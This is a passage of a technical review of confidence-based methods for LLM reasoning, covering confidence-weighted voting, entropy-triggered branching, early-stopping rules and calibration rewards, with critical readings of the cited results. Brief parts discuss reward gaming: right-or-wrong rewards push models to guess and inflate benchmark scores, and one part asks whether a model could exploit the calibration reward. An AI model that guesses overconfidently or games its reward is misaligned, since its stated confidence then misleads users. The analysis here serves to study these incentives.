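Suppose the average confidence in six successive stretches of a trace is 17, 16, 11, 15, 17 and 18. The average for the whole trace is 15.7, which hides the weak third stretch. The trace looks poor if it is scored by its lowest stretch (11) and excellent if it is scored by its final one (18). If a trace is shorter than one window, all three scores equal its overall average.

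DeepConf then keeps the top 10 or top 90 percent of traces and takes a weighted vote among them. With 512 traces, that leaves about 51 or 461. Fu and colleagues tested 23 combinations of five open models with four mathematics competitions and GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. Majority voting over 512 traces averaged 83.0 percent. These are the averages for DeepConf:

| Trace score | Weighting only | Top 90 percent | Top 10 percent |
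|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole trace | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Lowest window | 83.0 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| Lowest tenth of windows | 83.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
| Final part | 83.2 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
| First tenth of the trace | 83.0 | 82.9 | 81.9 |

Weighting alone had almost no effect. Strict filtering improved results by 0.9 to 1.5 points, except when the score came from the start of the trace, where the model is still restating the problem and planning.

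Most of the gain from the final-part score came from one model. DeepSeek-8B, a small Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, improved by an average of 5.5 points with the top 10 percent filter. The other four models improved by an average of 0.4 points, with 11 gains, 6 losses and a tie. Qwen3-32B rose from 85.3 to 89.4 percent on AIME 2024, but its score changed by less than half a point on three other sets and fell by 2.1 points on the remaining one.

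The best-known result is for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025. Its accuracy was 91.8 percent with one trace, 97.0 percent with a majority vote of 512, and 99.9 percent with the final-part score and the top 10 percent filter. On HMMT 2025, the Harvard-MIT tournament, the same filter lowered its accuracy from 92.9 to 88.9 percent. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems on which the model is confident in a wrong answer, and they recommend the top 90 percent filter as safer. Both contests have 30 problems, so each problem counts for 3.3 points. The gain over majority voting on AIME is slightly less than one problem, and the loss on HMMT is slightly more. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 repeated votes, which reduces the noise from sampling traces but not the uncertainty from testing on only 30 problems.

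Fu and colleagues already considered AIME 2025 saturated in August 2025. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) reports that Nemotron3-30B, a much smaller open model from Nvidia, scores 90.2 percent on AIME 2025 with one trace and 96.7 percent with majority voting. The same model scores 70.8 and 81.0 percent on the newer HMMT February 2026, which leaves more room for improvement. The strongest models of late 2026 solve far harder problems, so these contests are now mainly useful for comparing methods on small open models.

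### Stopping weak traces early

The online version of DeepConf saves tokens by abandoning traces before they finish:

1. Write 16 complete warm-up traces for the problem and find the lowest window of each.
2. Set a threshold at the lowest score among the top 10 percent of these traces (DeepConf-low) or the top 90 percent (DeepConf-high).
3. Add up the weighted votes. If the leading answer has at least 95 percent of the total weight, return it.
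4. Otherwise start another trace, and stop it as soon as its current window falls below the threshold. A stopped trace doesn't vote.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the answers reach consensus or the budget runs out.

Ten percent of 16 is one or two traces, so DeepConf-low sets a high threshold and abandons most new traces. On AIME 2025, it cut GPT-OSS-120B's tokens by 84.7 percent compared with 512 full traces, with an accuracy of 97.9 percent. The 99.9 percent accuracy came from the offline version, which writes every trace in full, so no single setting achieved both that accuracy and the 84.7 percent saving. Across the tests, DeepConf-low saved 44 to 85 percent of tokens, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 82.5 to 78.1 percent. DeepConf-high saved 17 to 59 percent with little change in accuracy.

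Much of the token saving comes from the consensus check, which plain majority voting could also use. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B used 200 million tokens to generate 512 full traces per problem. DeepConf-low used 140 million without the consensus check and 66 million with it. DeepConf-high used 194 million without the check and 88 million with it, so abandoning weak traces in that setting saved only 3 percent by itself.

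For a fair comparison, the other methods must therefore be allowed to stop early too. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) introduces TACS, which varies the number of traces but completes each one it starts. TACS reached 79.5 percent accuracy with 17.6 percent of the tokens used by a 256-trace majority vote. Two older rules for ending a vote early reached about 78.7 percent accuracy with 36 and 42 percent of the majority vote's tokens. Both online versions of DeepConf were less accurate than TACS and used at least as many tokens.

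Published comparisons can also mix results from different experiments. *DeepPrune* (2025), which removes redundant traces, lists 90.0 percent for its method on AIME 2025 and 80.2 percent for DeepConf-low. The second figure is the same one Fu and colleagues published for Qwen3-32B, so it may not come from a new run under the same conditions.

### Later tests of confidence voting

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable replication in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*. They ran DeepConf's official code on four open models and four contests, again with 512 traces. Majority voting averaged 69.2 percent, weighting by average confidence averaged 69.8 percent, and the final-part score with the top 10 percent filter averaged 72.9 percent. The filter solved 18 more of the 480 problems than majority voting and scored lower in only one of the 16 combinations of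 model and contest.

Wang and colleagues' own method averaged 74.6 percent. It gives extra credit to traces whose confidence rises between the first and last tenths, a pattern they found more often in correct traces. It then multiplies an answer's average score by the square root of its number of votes, so that a large count is less likely to outweigh confidence. The size of the extra credit has to be set for each model, using a few questions with known answers. They excluded Qwen3 because they expected its training to disrupt the pattern, so the method may not work on every reasoning model.

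In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) found much less benefit from DeepConf's scores. They trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a trace is correct from the confidence values of its last 2,048 tokens, without seeing the question or the trace's text. They trained it on 600 questions per dataset, with 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The votes below are for 300 other questions per dataset. MATH contains competition problems, and the MMLU questions are multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics.

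| Vote over 128 traces | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 93.3 | 94.7 | 81.7 |
| Final part, top 90 percent | 93.7 | 94.7 | 82.0 |
| Final part, top 10 percent | 92.3 | 93.7 | 74.7 |
| Lowest tenth of windows, top 90 percent | 93.7 | 94.7 | 81.3 |
| Lowest tenth of windows, top 10 percent | 92.0 | 92.7 | 73.3 |
| NeuralConf | 94.1 | 94.9 | 82.4 |

With the 90 percent filter, DeepConf's scores changed the result by at most one question in 300. The 10 percent filter lowered accuracy on all three datasets, especially MMLU. NeuralConf was the most accurate method on all three, but its lead over majority voting was about two questions on GSM8K and MMLU and less than one on MATH. Such small differences could easily disappear with another 300 questions.

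Liu and colleagues attribute the harm from strict filtering to the smaller trace budget, since keeping a tenth of 128 traces leaves only 13 votes instead of 51. They did not vary the budget to test this explanation, and one of Fu and colleagues' results suggests otherwise. Qwen3-32B scored 87.9 percent on AIME 2024 using DeepConf-low with only 32 traces per problem, compared with 84.8 percent using a majority vote over 512 traces. The smaller model and the multiple-choice format could also explain the losses. When there are only a few options, confident traces can easily agree on the same wrong option.

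Weighting without filtering has continued to improve little on majority voting. Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five question sets, with eight traces per problem. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than majority voting after correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five passed the usual significance threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5 percent of the time, and when they differed, the weighted answer was right in 56.3 percent of cases.

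Filtering traces gives small gains when researchers choose its strictness on separate questions. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) tested this on votes of 160 traces from each of four sources, filtering by each trace's average log-probability. Three sources gained about half a point. The fourth, whose errors were the most correlated, gained nothing overall; it improved in 6 of 16 settings and got worse in another 6.

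Changing the sampling temperature can improve accuracy more than weighting votes by confidence. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tested a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K with eight traces. DeepConf scored 33.4 percent, slightly above the 31.6 percent of plain voting at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised plain voting to 41.3 percent. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) also reported a small gain from DeepConf for agents that operate websites. On one benchmark, its best version scored 43.8 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for majority voting.

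### When confidence can improve a vote

A vote compares traces for the same problem, so a confidence score helps only if right and wrong traces for that problem tend to get different scores. A score can do well on the usual tests by only separating easy questions from hard ones. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a score that is always 0.95 on questions the model gets right 95 percent of the time and 0.05 on those it gets right 5 percent of the time. This score gives every trace for a question the same weight, so it cannot change the result of any vote.

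They measured how often a right answer scored above a wrong answer to the same question and averaged the results over nine models and four datasets. The last column shows how many fewer traces a weighted vote over ten traces used than a majority vote with the same accuracy.

| Confidence score | ECE after recalibration | Right answer scores higher | Traces saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
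| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

Of the confidence scores used to weight votes, P(True) was the most useful and the best-calibrated score was the least useful. P(True) scored the right answer above the wrong one in only 62 percent of pairs, but a vote over ten traces weighted by P(True) was as accurate as an unweighted majority vote over an average of 18.6 traces.

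The best score also depends on the model. Iwase and colleagues computed AUROC for each problem and averaged the results. On AIME 2025, DeepConf's final-part score had an average AUROC of 0.703 for GPT-OSS-120B but only 0.465 for Nemotron3-30B. For Ministral3-14B, the average was between 0.349 and 0.421 on all four question sets, so wrong traces usually scored higher than right ones and weighting by this score would favour them. Althoubi found a similar reversal in Qwen3-8B, where higher probability on the answer tokens predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

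Iwase and colleagues propose testing each trace without token probabilities. They cut the trace after 75 percent of its tokens, have the model write the rest again, and check whether it reaches the same answer. On HMMT February 2026, GPT-OSS-20B repeated its right answers 78.3 percent of the time and its wrong ones 29.7 percent. If the two answers match, that answer gets a full vote. If they differ, each gets a fraction of a vote. For a problem with just one right and one wrong answer, and those repetition rates, voting this way over many traces would return the right answer whenever more than 27.5 percent of the original traces reached it, compared with more than 50 percent for plain voting.

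This score had the highest AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Weighting votes by it matched the best accuracy of majority voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, including those spent on rewriting. The weighting offered little advantage when a single trace was already nearly as accurate as a large vote.

A developer can check whether confidence will improve a particular vote as follows:

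1. Take a few hundred questions with known answers and sample as many traces for each as the finished system will use.
2. Count the questions where the majority is wrong but at least one trace is right, since only these can improve. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), 16 traces included a right answer for 87.2 percent of trivia questions, but weighting by trained stated confidence, which a later section covers, raised accuracy only from 78.6 to 79.1 percent.
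3. Compute each score's AUROC within questions, and compare it with that of a simple preference for shorter traces.
4. On half of the questions, compare plain voting, exponential weights and filters that keep the top 90, 50 and 10 percent. Test the best rule on the other half.
5. Count how many votes the new rule corrects and how many it spoils. A rule that corrects six and spoils five has shown no reliable benefit.
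6. When comparing token costs, let plain majority voting stop at consensus too.

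## Deciding when to branch, continue or stop reasoning

Uncertainty estimates can also guide how a model works on an answer. Before the first token, they can help determine whether a question needs reasoning, a document search or a larger model. Partway through, a rise in uncertainty can trigger a search for better continuations, and a lasting fall can be a reason to stop and answer. Each check takes computation, so a method reduces the total only if it avoids more computation than it adds.

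### Whether to reason at all

*SABER* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B with and without reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, skipping the reasoning cut the average output from 2,113 to 369 tokens and lowered accuracy only from 94.7 to 92.1 percent. On AIME problems, skipping it lowered accuracy from 56.3 to 43.8 percent. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) cites earlier work finding that step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, helps mainly on mathematical and symbolic problems and can reduce performance on some other tasks.

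A gate is a rule that sends only some questions to the method that uses more compute. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) bases its gate on the question alone. The method prompts the model to say whether it can answer accurately, yes or no, and reads the probability of "Yes" without generating any text. The paper's main score, Internal Confidence, repeats this calculation at every layer of the network and at the last few tokens of the prompt, so it needs a model with open weights. It then averages the results with weights proportional to exp(−αd²), where d is the distance from the last layer and token. Suppose α is 1 and the last three layers, counting backwards, give "Yes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. Their weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the average is 0.65.

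For Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, this averaging did not improve the ranking. Averaging gave an AUROC of 0.647 on trivia and 0.607 on science questions, compared with 0.649 and 0.613 for the last layer alone. On grade-school mathematics, the last layer scored only 0.533, close to chance. The trained probes described earlier predicted correctness in advance much better, but they need labelled questions. Even so, Chen and colleagues found a threshold at which Phi-3-mini could skip some document searches on trivia without losing accuracy.

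A gate that decides when to reason should predict whether reasoning will change the result, which is different from predicting whether the direct answer is wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model gets 66 right either way, 19 only with reasoning, 4 only without it, and 11 wrong either way. Always reasoning gives 85 right answers. A gate with a perfect confidence score would send the 30 questions with wrong direct answers to reasoning and get 89 right, but 11 of those 30 traces would be wasted because the model would still be wrong. A developer can measure these four counts for a real model by running a few hundred labelled questions with and without reasoning.

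Low confidence also does not show which treatment would help. The model may need a document to answer a question about an obscure fact, or more reasoning to complete a hard calculation. Mei and colleagues found that extra reasoning barely improved accuracy on short factual questions, which is a reason to test each treatment separately.

### Building a tree at uncertain tokens

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Tree*, replace a set of separate traces with a tree that forks where the model hesitates:

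1. Compute the entropy of each next-token distribution. Below a threshold, sample a token as usual.
2. At or above the threshold, look at the likeliest token's attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each earlier token. Fork only if the largest of these weights also reaches a threshold.
3. Start one branch from each of the b likeliest tokens. Apply the same rules within every branch, working on the branches with the fewest forks first.
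4. When the tree has 20 branch ends, called leaves, stop forking and sample each one to its final answer.

Both thresholds are set at the 80th percentile. The attention filter is meant to skip words such as "the" and "it", where high entropy usually reflects a choice of grammar. With two branches per fork, each fork adds one leaf, so 19 forks reach the limit, and in a long solution most of them will come early. Early forks seem to help. On MATH-500, raising the entropy threshold to the 90th percentile moved the forks later and made the results worse. Forking at random tokens also gave worse results.

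The tests compared 20 leaves of the tree with 20 independent samples, using three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and seven sets of mathematics and science questions. The measure was pass@20, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 20. The tree scored higher in 15 of the 21 comparisons, lower in 2 and the same in 4. Using the tree instead of independent samples raised the 7B model's score on AIME 2025 from 23.3 to 36.7 percent, which is four more problems, but lowered the 14B model's score on MATH-500 from 88.4 to 85.6 percent.

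Pass@20 tends to rise with the variety of answers, even when no program could tell which leaf is right. On GPQA, which offers four options per question, 20 random guesses would include the right one 99.7 percent of the time. The entropy of the leaves' answers also serves as a disagreement score. Its AUROC, averaged over the paper's 12 combinations of model and dataset, was 0.718, compared with 0.712 for independent samples. The share of leaves that give an answer is not an estimate of the model's probability for that answer, because a token gets its own branch whether the model gave it a probability of 0.6 or 0.1.

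The leaves share their opening text, so a tree should need fewer new tokens than 20 separate traces, though only slightly fewer if the forks come early. Wei and colleagues matched the number of leaves to the number of samples, so their comparison does not show how the methods perform with equal numbers of tokens.

### Trying a few continuations

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, keep one main trace and repair it locally. They first studied the errors of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using Gemini 3 Pro to label each step. Over 85 percent of the transitions from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30 percent of the trace, usually with a jump in entropy. When they restarted each failed trace several times from just before the error, more than 20 percent of the traces reached a right answer at least once.

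GUARD looks for jumps in token entropy only at the start of a new paragraph. If the first token's entropy is above the 90th percentile of the trace so far, the model writes three continuations of 200 tokens each. One continues normally, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest mean token entropy. Once the model has used 80 percent of its 10,000-token budget, GUARD stops branching and ends the reasoning the next time the model would write "Wait".

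These are the averages over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming:

| Model | Accuracy without GUARD | Tokens | Accuracy with GUARD | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.2% | 6,600 | 45.0% | 7,300 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% | 6,000 | 59.8% | 6,700 |
| QwQ-32B | 61.8% | 6,600 | 71.3% | 7,500 |

The token counts are average output lengths and may leave out the discarded continuations. Each intervention discards 400 tokens, so ten of them would add 4,000, more than half the length of a typical output. Without the forced ending, the 7B model's accuracy dropped from 59.8 to 53.0 percent, only 1.7 points above the plain model. Part of GUARD's benefit therefore probably comes from getting an answer before the budget runs out, which doesn't require measuring uncertainty.

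The paper's comparisons with rival methods also call for caution. For one of them, Entro-duction, it reports identical accuracies and token counts for the 7B and 32B models on all eight benchmarks, so at least one model's results are probably a copying error.

### Interrupting generation to search

*Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (da Luz, Brandão and colleagues, 2026) introduces PREGU, which starts a larger search when entropy is high. The model begins five solutions and stops each one at the first token whose entropy reaches 3.0 bits (2.08 nats), the entropy of eight equally likely tokens. From each stopping point, an existing method called Soft Reasoning makes small random changes to the next token's embedding, each of which leads to a different completion. The model checks its own completions, a second score rates their fluency, and the search uses both ratings to choose its next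 changes. PREGU returns the completion with the best total score.

With Llama-3-8B, PREGU solved 82.6 percent of grade-school math problems, against 79.4 percent for Soft Reasoning started from the prompt. It scored 35.2 against 28.2 percent on a harder version of that benchmark, but lower on SVAMP, another set of word problems, at 87.4 against 88.2. With Mistral-7B, scores rose on all four benchmarks, by 2.0 to 6.9 points. Da Luz and colleagues leave measurements of running time and compute to future work. PREGU runs a separate search for each of five partial solutions, which must take several times as much compute as generating one answer.

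The highest-entropy words included "For", "Given" and "Since". Such words can introduce a new line of argument, but they can also reflect a choice of phrasing, like the first word of the Edinburgh answer. PREGU stops at the first high value, so one meaningless spike is enough to start its search. Averaging over a continuation, as GUARD does, reduces the effect of any single word on the choice of branch, but it does not prevent the false alarm. A developer can check for false alarms by sampling several continuations at the trigger points and at random points, and seeing whether the final answers vary more at the trigger points.

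### Stopping within an error limit

Stopping rules usually rely on trial answers. At intervals, the software adds a phrase such as "Final Answer" to the unfinished reasoning and records what the model writes next. One rule, DEER, stops the reasoning when the model's confidence in its trial answer passes a threshold. Another, Dynasor, stops it when successive trial answers agree. Otherwise, the software removes the trial answer and the model continues reasoning.

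Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, use two thresholds. The upper one stops reasoning when the model seems to have settled on an answer, and the lower one gives up on a question that looks hopeless. The lower threshold rises with the number of tokens written, ω:

lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω − sB)))

B is the token budget, l and u are the lowest and highest values of the threshold, c sets how steeply it rises, and s sets the position of the rise. With B = 10,000, l = 0, u = 0.95, c = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 0.05 after 2,000 tokens, 0.48 after 5,000 and 0.90 after 8,000. A trace with a confidence of 0.40 may continue at 2,000 tokens but not at 5,000.

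The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method uses a labelled validation set to set the thresholds. For the upper threshold, the error rate is the share of all questions that stop there with a wrong answer. A small validation set can make this rate look too low by chance, so the method adds a correction of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of questions and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding the limit. It then picks the threshold that wastes the fewest reasoning steps among those whose corrected rate is within the limit. The following example uses an invented validation set with n = 200, δ = 0.1 and an error limit of 15 percent, and measures waste in average tokens for simplicity.

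| Upper threshold | Questions stopped | Stopped with a wrong answer | Error rate | Corrected rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 180 | 30 | 15.0% | 22.6% | 3,100 |
| 0.90 | 160 | 18 | 9.0% | 16.6% | 4,000 |
| 0.95 | 140 | 12 | 6.0% | 13.6% | 4,900 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 2.5% | 10.1% | 6,600 |

The developer would choose 0.80 without the correction, but 0.95 is the lowest threshold that passes with it. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so a stricter version of the method divides δ by the number tried. With four thresholds, the correction grows from 7.6 to 9.6 points, which raises the corrected error rate at 0.95 to 15.6 percent, and only 0.99 passes. The error rate is measured over all 200 questions. It is higher among the 140 answers stopped at 0.95, where 12 are wrong, or 8.6 percent.

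Because of the correction, certifying a strict limit requires many labelled questions. With δ = 0.1, a 5 percent limit requires at least 461, even if none of the stopped answers is wrong.

The error for the lower threshold is the share of remaining checks at which the trial answer would have been right. If the software abandons the problem at the first of ten checks and the model would have found the right answer only at the tenth, the error is 0.1, even though the user loses a right answer. A developer who cares about final accuracy should therefore count lost answers separately.

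Wang and colleagues tested the procedure with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, setting thresholds on 50 questions in each of 40 random splits. The error rate on the remaining questions often exceeded the limit with uncorrected thresholds, but generally stayed below it with corrected ones. The lower threshold saved many tokens when at least half of the questions were unsolvable, but few when three-quarters were solvable. When the validation traces were shorter than the test traces, the lower threshold performed badly because its shape depends on how long reasoning usually takes.

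### Waiting for lasting convergence

Confidence can rise briefly and then fall again, so a rule that acts on one reading may stop too early. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He et al., 2026) accumulates evidence over many readings. Averaged over many traces, the entropy of the trial answers was high while the model explored, then dropped sharply. Accuracy rose from below 20 percent before the drop to above 60 percent after it. On hard problems, the drop came a little over halfway through the trace.

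Their rule is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, a standard statistical method for detecting a change in a stream of measurements:

1. Use 100 example traces to estimate how often each entropy value occurs before and after the drop.
2. During a new trace, get a trial answer every 128 tokens and compute its mean token entropy.
3. Take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier this value is after the drop than before it.
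4. Add the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative. Stop when it reaches a threshold h.

Suppose low readings are four times as likely after the drop as before it, and high readings are four times as likely before it as after. Each low reading then adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the CUSUM total, and each high reading subtracts the same amount. With a threshold of h = 4, the readings low, high, low, low, low give totals of 1.39, 0, 1.39, 2.77 and 4.16. CUSUM stops at the fifth reading, while a rule that acts on one low reading would stop at the first.

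Readings that indicate convergence are often followed by readings that indicate exploration. This happened at least once in 63 percent of traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025. On these traces, full reasoning was right 55.6 percent of the time, CUSUM 54.1, Dynasor 46.9 and DEER 41.0. The comparison favours CUSUM, but the accuracy figures are doubtful because the paper's breakdown by type of trace implies an overall accuracy of about 62 percent, while its main results list 41.0 percent for the same model and test.

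Across three models and three benchmarks, CUSUM reduced average output by about 10 percent, from 13,814 to 12,413 tokens, and lowered accuracy from 64.3 to 63.1 percent. The savings are modest partly because Xu and colleagues chose cautious thresholds, with h = 35 for the DeepSeek model, 65 for Qwen3-14B and 125 for Qwen3-4B. By their formula, these values imply a wait of 40 to 95 readings after convergence, or roughly 5,000 to 12,000 tokens. The DeepSeek model would wait more than three times as long with h = 125 as with h = 35, so developers need to set h again for each model.

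### Testing whether an answer is stable

CUSUM detects when a model has settled on an answer, whether or not the answer is right. On AIME 2025, it also cut 20.4 percent from the length of the DeepSeek traces that had converged on wrong answers. This saves tokens on questions the model would have missed anyway, but the user still gets a wrong answer that looks settled.

Cheng and colleagues designed SABER because models are often confident in wrong answers. Each time the model writes "Wait", SABER samples four answers of at most ten tokens to each of two prompts. The neutral prompt asks the model to summarise, while the adversarial prompt begins "Wait, I think my previous reasoning was incorrect" and asks for a corrected answer. On olympiad problems, traces that led to right answers became more resistant to the adversarial prompt as they progressed, while those that led to wrong answers remained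 unstable.

The stopping score is α × agreement + (1 − α) × exp(−3 × gap), where gap is the difference in average confidence between the two prompts. To measure agreement, SABER counts how often each prompt produces each answer. It then adds up the smaller of each answer's two counts and divides by the sum of the larger ones. For example, if the neutral prompt gives 42 four times, and the adversarial one gives 42 three times and 17 once, agreement is 3/5. With a confidence gap of 0.1 and α = 0.7, the score is 0.64, and the model continues reasoning. If all eight answers were 42, with the same gap, the score would be 0.92. That is enough to stop the DeepSeek model, whose threshold is 0.9, but not the Qwen3 models, whose threshold is 0.95.

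With this formula, SABER can stop even when the model is evenly split between two answers. For example, if each prompt gives 42 twice and 17 twice, with equal average confidence, agreement is 1 and SABER would stop. Requiring a clear majority within each set of answers would fix this.

On three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, SABER used 30.2 to 39.8 percent fewer tokens than full reasoning and scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because Cheng and colleagues chose α separately for different models and datasets, apparently using the test questions. On the olympiad benchmark, α = 0.3 raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59.0 to 61.5 percent, but α = 0.7 lowered it to 58.4 percent.

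### Counting the cost of the checks

Fewer reasoning tokens do not guarantee a faster answer, since each trial answer interrupts generation. Xu and colleagues measured both on AIME 2025. Their text names Qwen3-4B, but the accuracies and token counts match the DeepSeek 7B model:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 14,556 | 504 |
| DEER | 37.5% | 12,148 | 460 |
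| Dynasor | 37.1% | 12,822 | 492 |
| CUSUM | 39.2% | 11,740 | 419 |

Dynasor reduced tokens by 12 percent but time by only 2 percent. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* found worse results when it counted every generated token, including trial answers. DEER used about four times as many tokens as full reasoning on GPQA with an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and it was slower than full reasoning on two DeepSeek models.

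The same paper's method, PUMA, avoids many of these checks. A small embedding model compares each reasoning step with the one before, and PUMA prompts for a trial answer only when the new step mostly repeats the old one. It normally stops reasoning if that answer is confident and the next check confirms it. Across five models, PUMA used 26.2 percent fewer tokens without losing average accuracy. Without the repetition test, the DeepSeek 7B model needed 3.3 times as many trial answers and lost 4.1 points of accuracy.

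Taking more samples per check also uses more tokens. When SABER's samples per prompt rose from 1 to 32 on MATH-500, the share of tokens used for checks grew from 3.3 to 22.7 percent. Most of the improvement in accuracy came by the fourth sample.

A developer can compare stopping rules without running the model again for each threshold:

1. Let the model finish its reasoning on a few hundred labelled questions, and save a trial answer and its confidence at every check.
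2. Replay each rule on the saved traces. Count the right final answers it loses and the wrong ones it avoids by stopping early.
3. Compare the rule with a fixed token limit that uses the same average number of tokens, including those spent on checks.
4. Measure running time on the deployed system, since replaying saved traces does not show the delay from interruptions.
5. Repeat the test when the usual reasoning length changes.

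## Rewarding a model for stating the right confidence

The methods described so far use a model's confidence without changing it. Reinforcement learning can change it, because the reward can depend on the model's stated confidence as well as its answer. The usual reward depends only on the answer, which favours guessing.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

RLVR usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes more generally that the best strategy under this grading is never to abstain. Popular benchmarks such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro use the same grading, so guessing improves a model's published scores too.

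When only correct answers earn a reward, GRPO discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. If a model writes one correct answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know", their advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58.

A penalty for wrong answers can remove this incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence target, t, in their instructions. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For a target of 75 percent, the penalty is three points. The model then learns when to answer, but its reader still can't tell whether it is 76 percent or 99 percent confident in an answer.

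RLVR also makes a model's stated confidence less well calibrated, though mostly on tasks outside its training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other tasks. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found the same pattern after training Qwen3-8B on mathematics. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.32 on mathematics and rose from 0.34 to 0.48 on six unfamiliar tasks.

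The improvement on HotpotQA came from better answers. The trained model was right 63.0 percent of the time and stated a confidence near 100 percent for almost every answer, which by itself gives an ECE of 0.37. RLVR had never trained the model to state a confidence, so the researchers added a sentence asking for one. The probability of its answer tokens still carried some information about its errors, ranking right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72.

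### Adding a calibration term

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Training goes as follows:

1. Prompt the model to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1.
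2. Sample 32 outputs for each question and check the answers.
3. Compute each reward, and subtract the average for that question. Unlike standard GRPO, do not divide by the standard deviation.
4. Update the model to make outputs with positive advantages more likely.

Suppose a model gives four answers, one correct with a stated confidence of 0.9, one wrong with 0.9, one wrong with 0.3 and one correct with 0.5. Their rewards are 0.99, −0.81, −0.09 and 0.75, which average 0.21. Subtracting this average gives advantages of +0.78, −1.02, −0.30 and +0.54. The update therefore discourages the wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence more than three times as strongly as the one given with 0.3.

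A model could conceivably exploit this reward by giving answers that are sure to be wrong with zero confidence, which would make it perfectly calibrated. The expected reward shows why that does not pay. If an answer has a chance p of being right, then

expected reward = p·[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)·q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so stating that chance maximizes the expected reward for any given answer. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right gets 0.36 on average and one with a 0.3 chance gets 0.09, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

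The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, lacks this second property. It replaces the squared gap with ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, stated with confidence 0.6, then has an expected reward of 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07. This is lower than the reward of 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and stated with zero confidence.

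| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR, honest confidence | Correctness plus log score, honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

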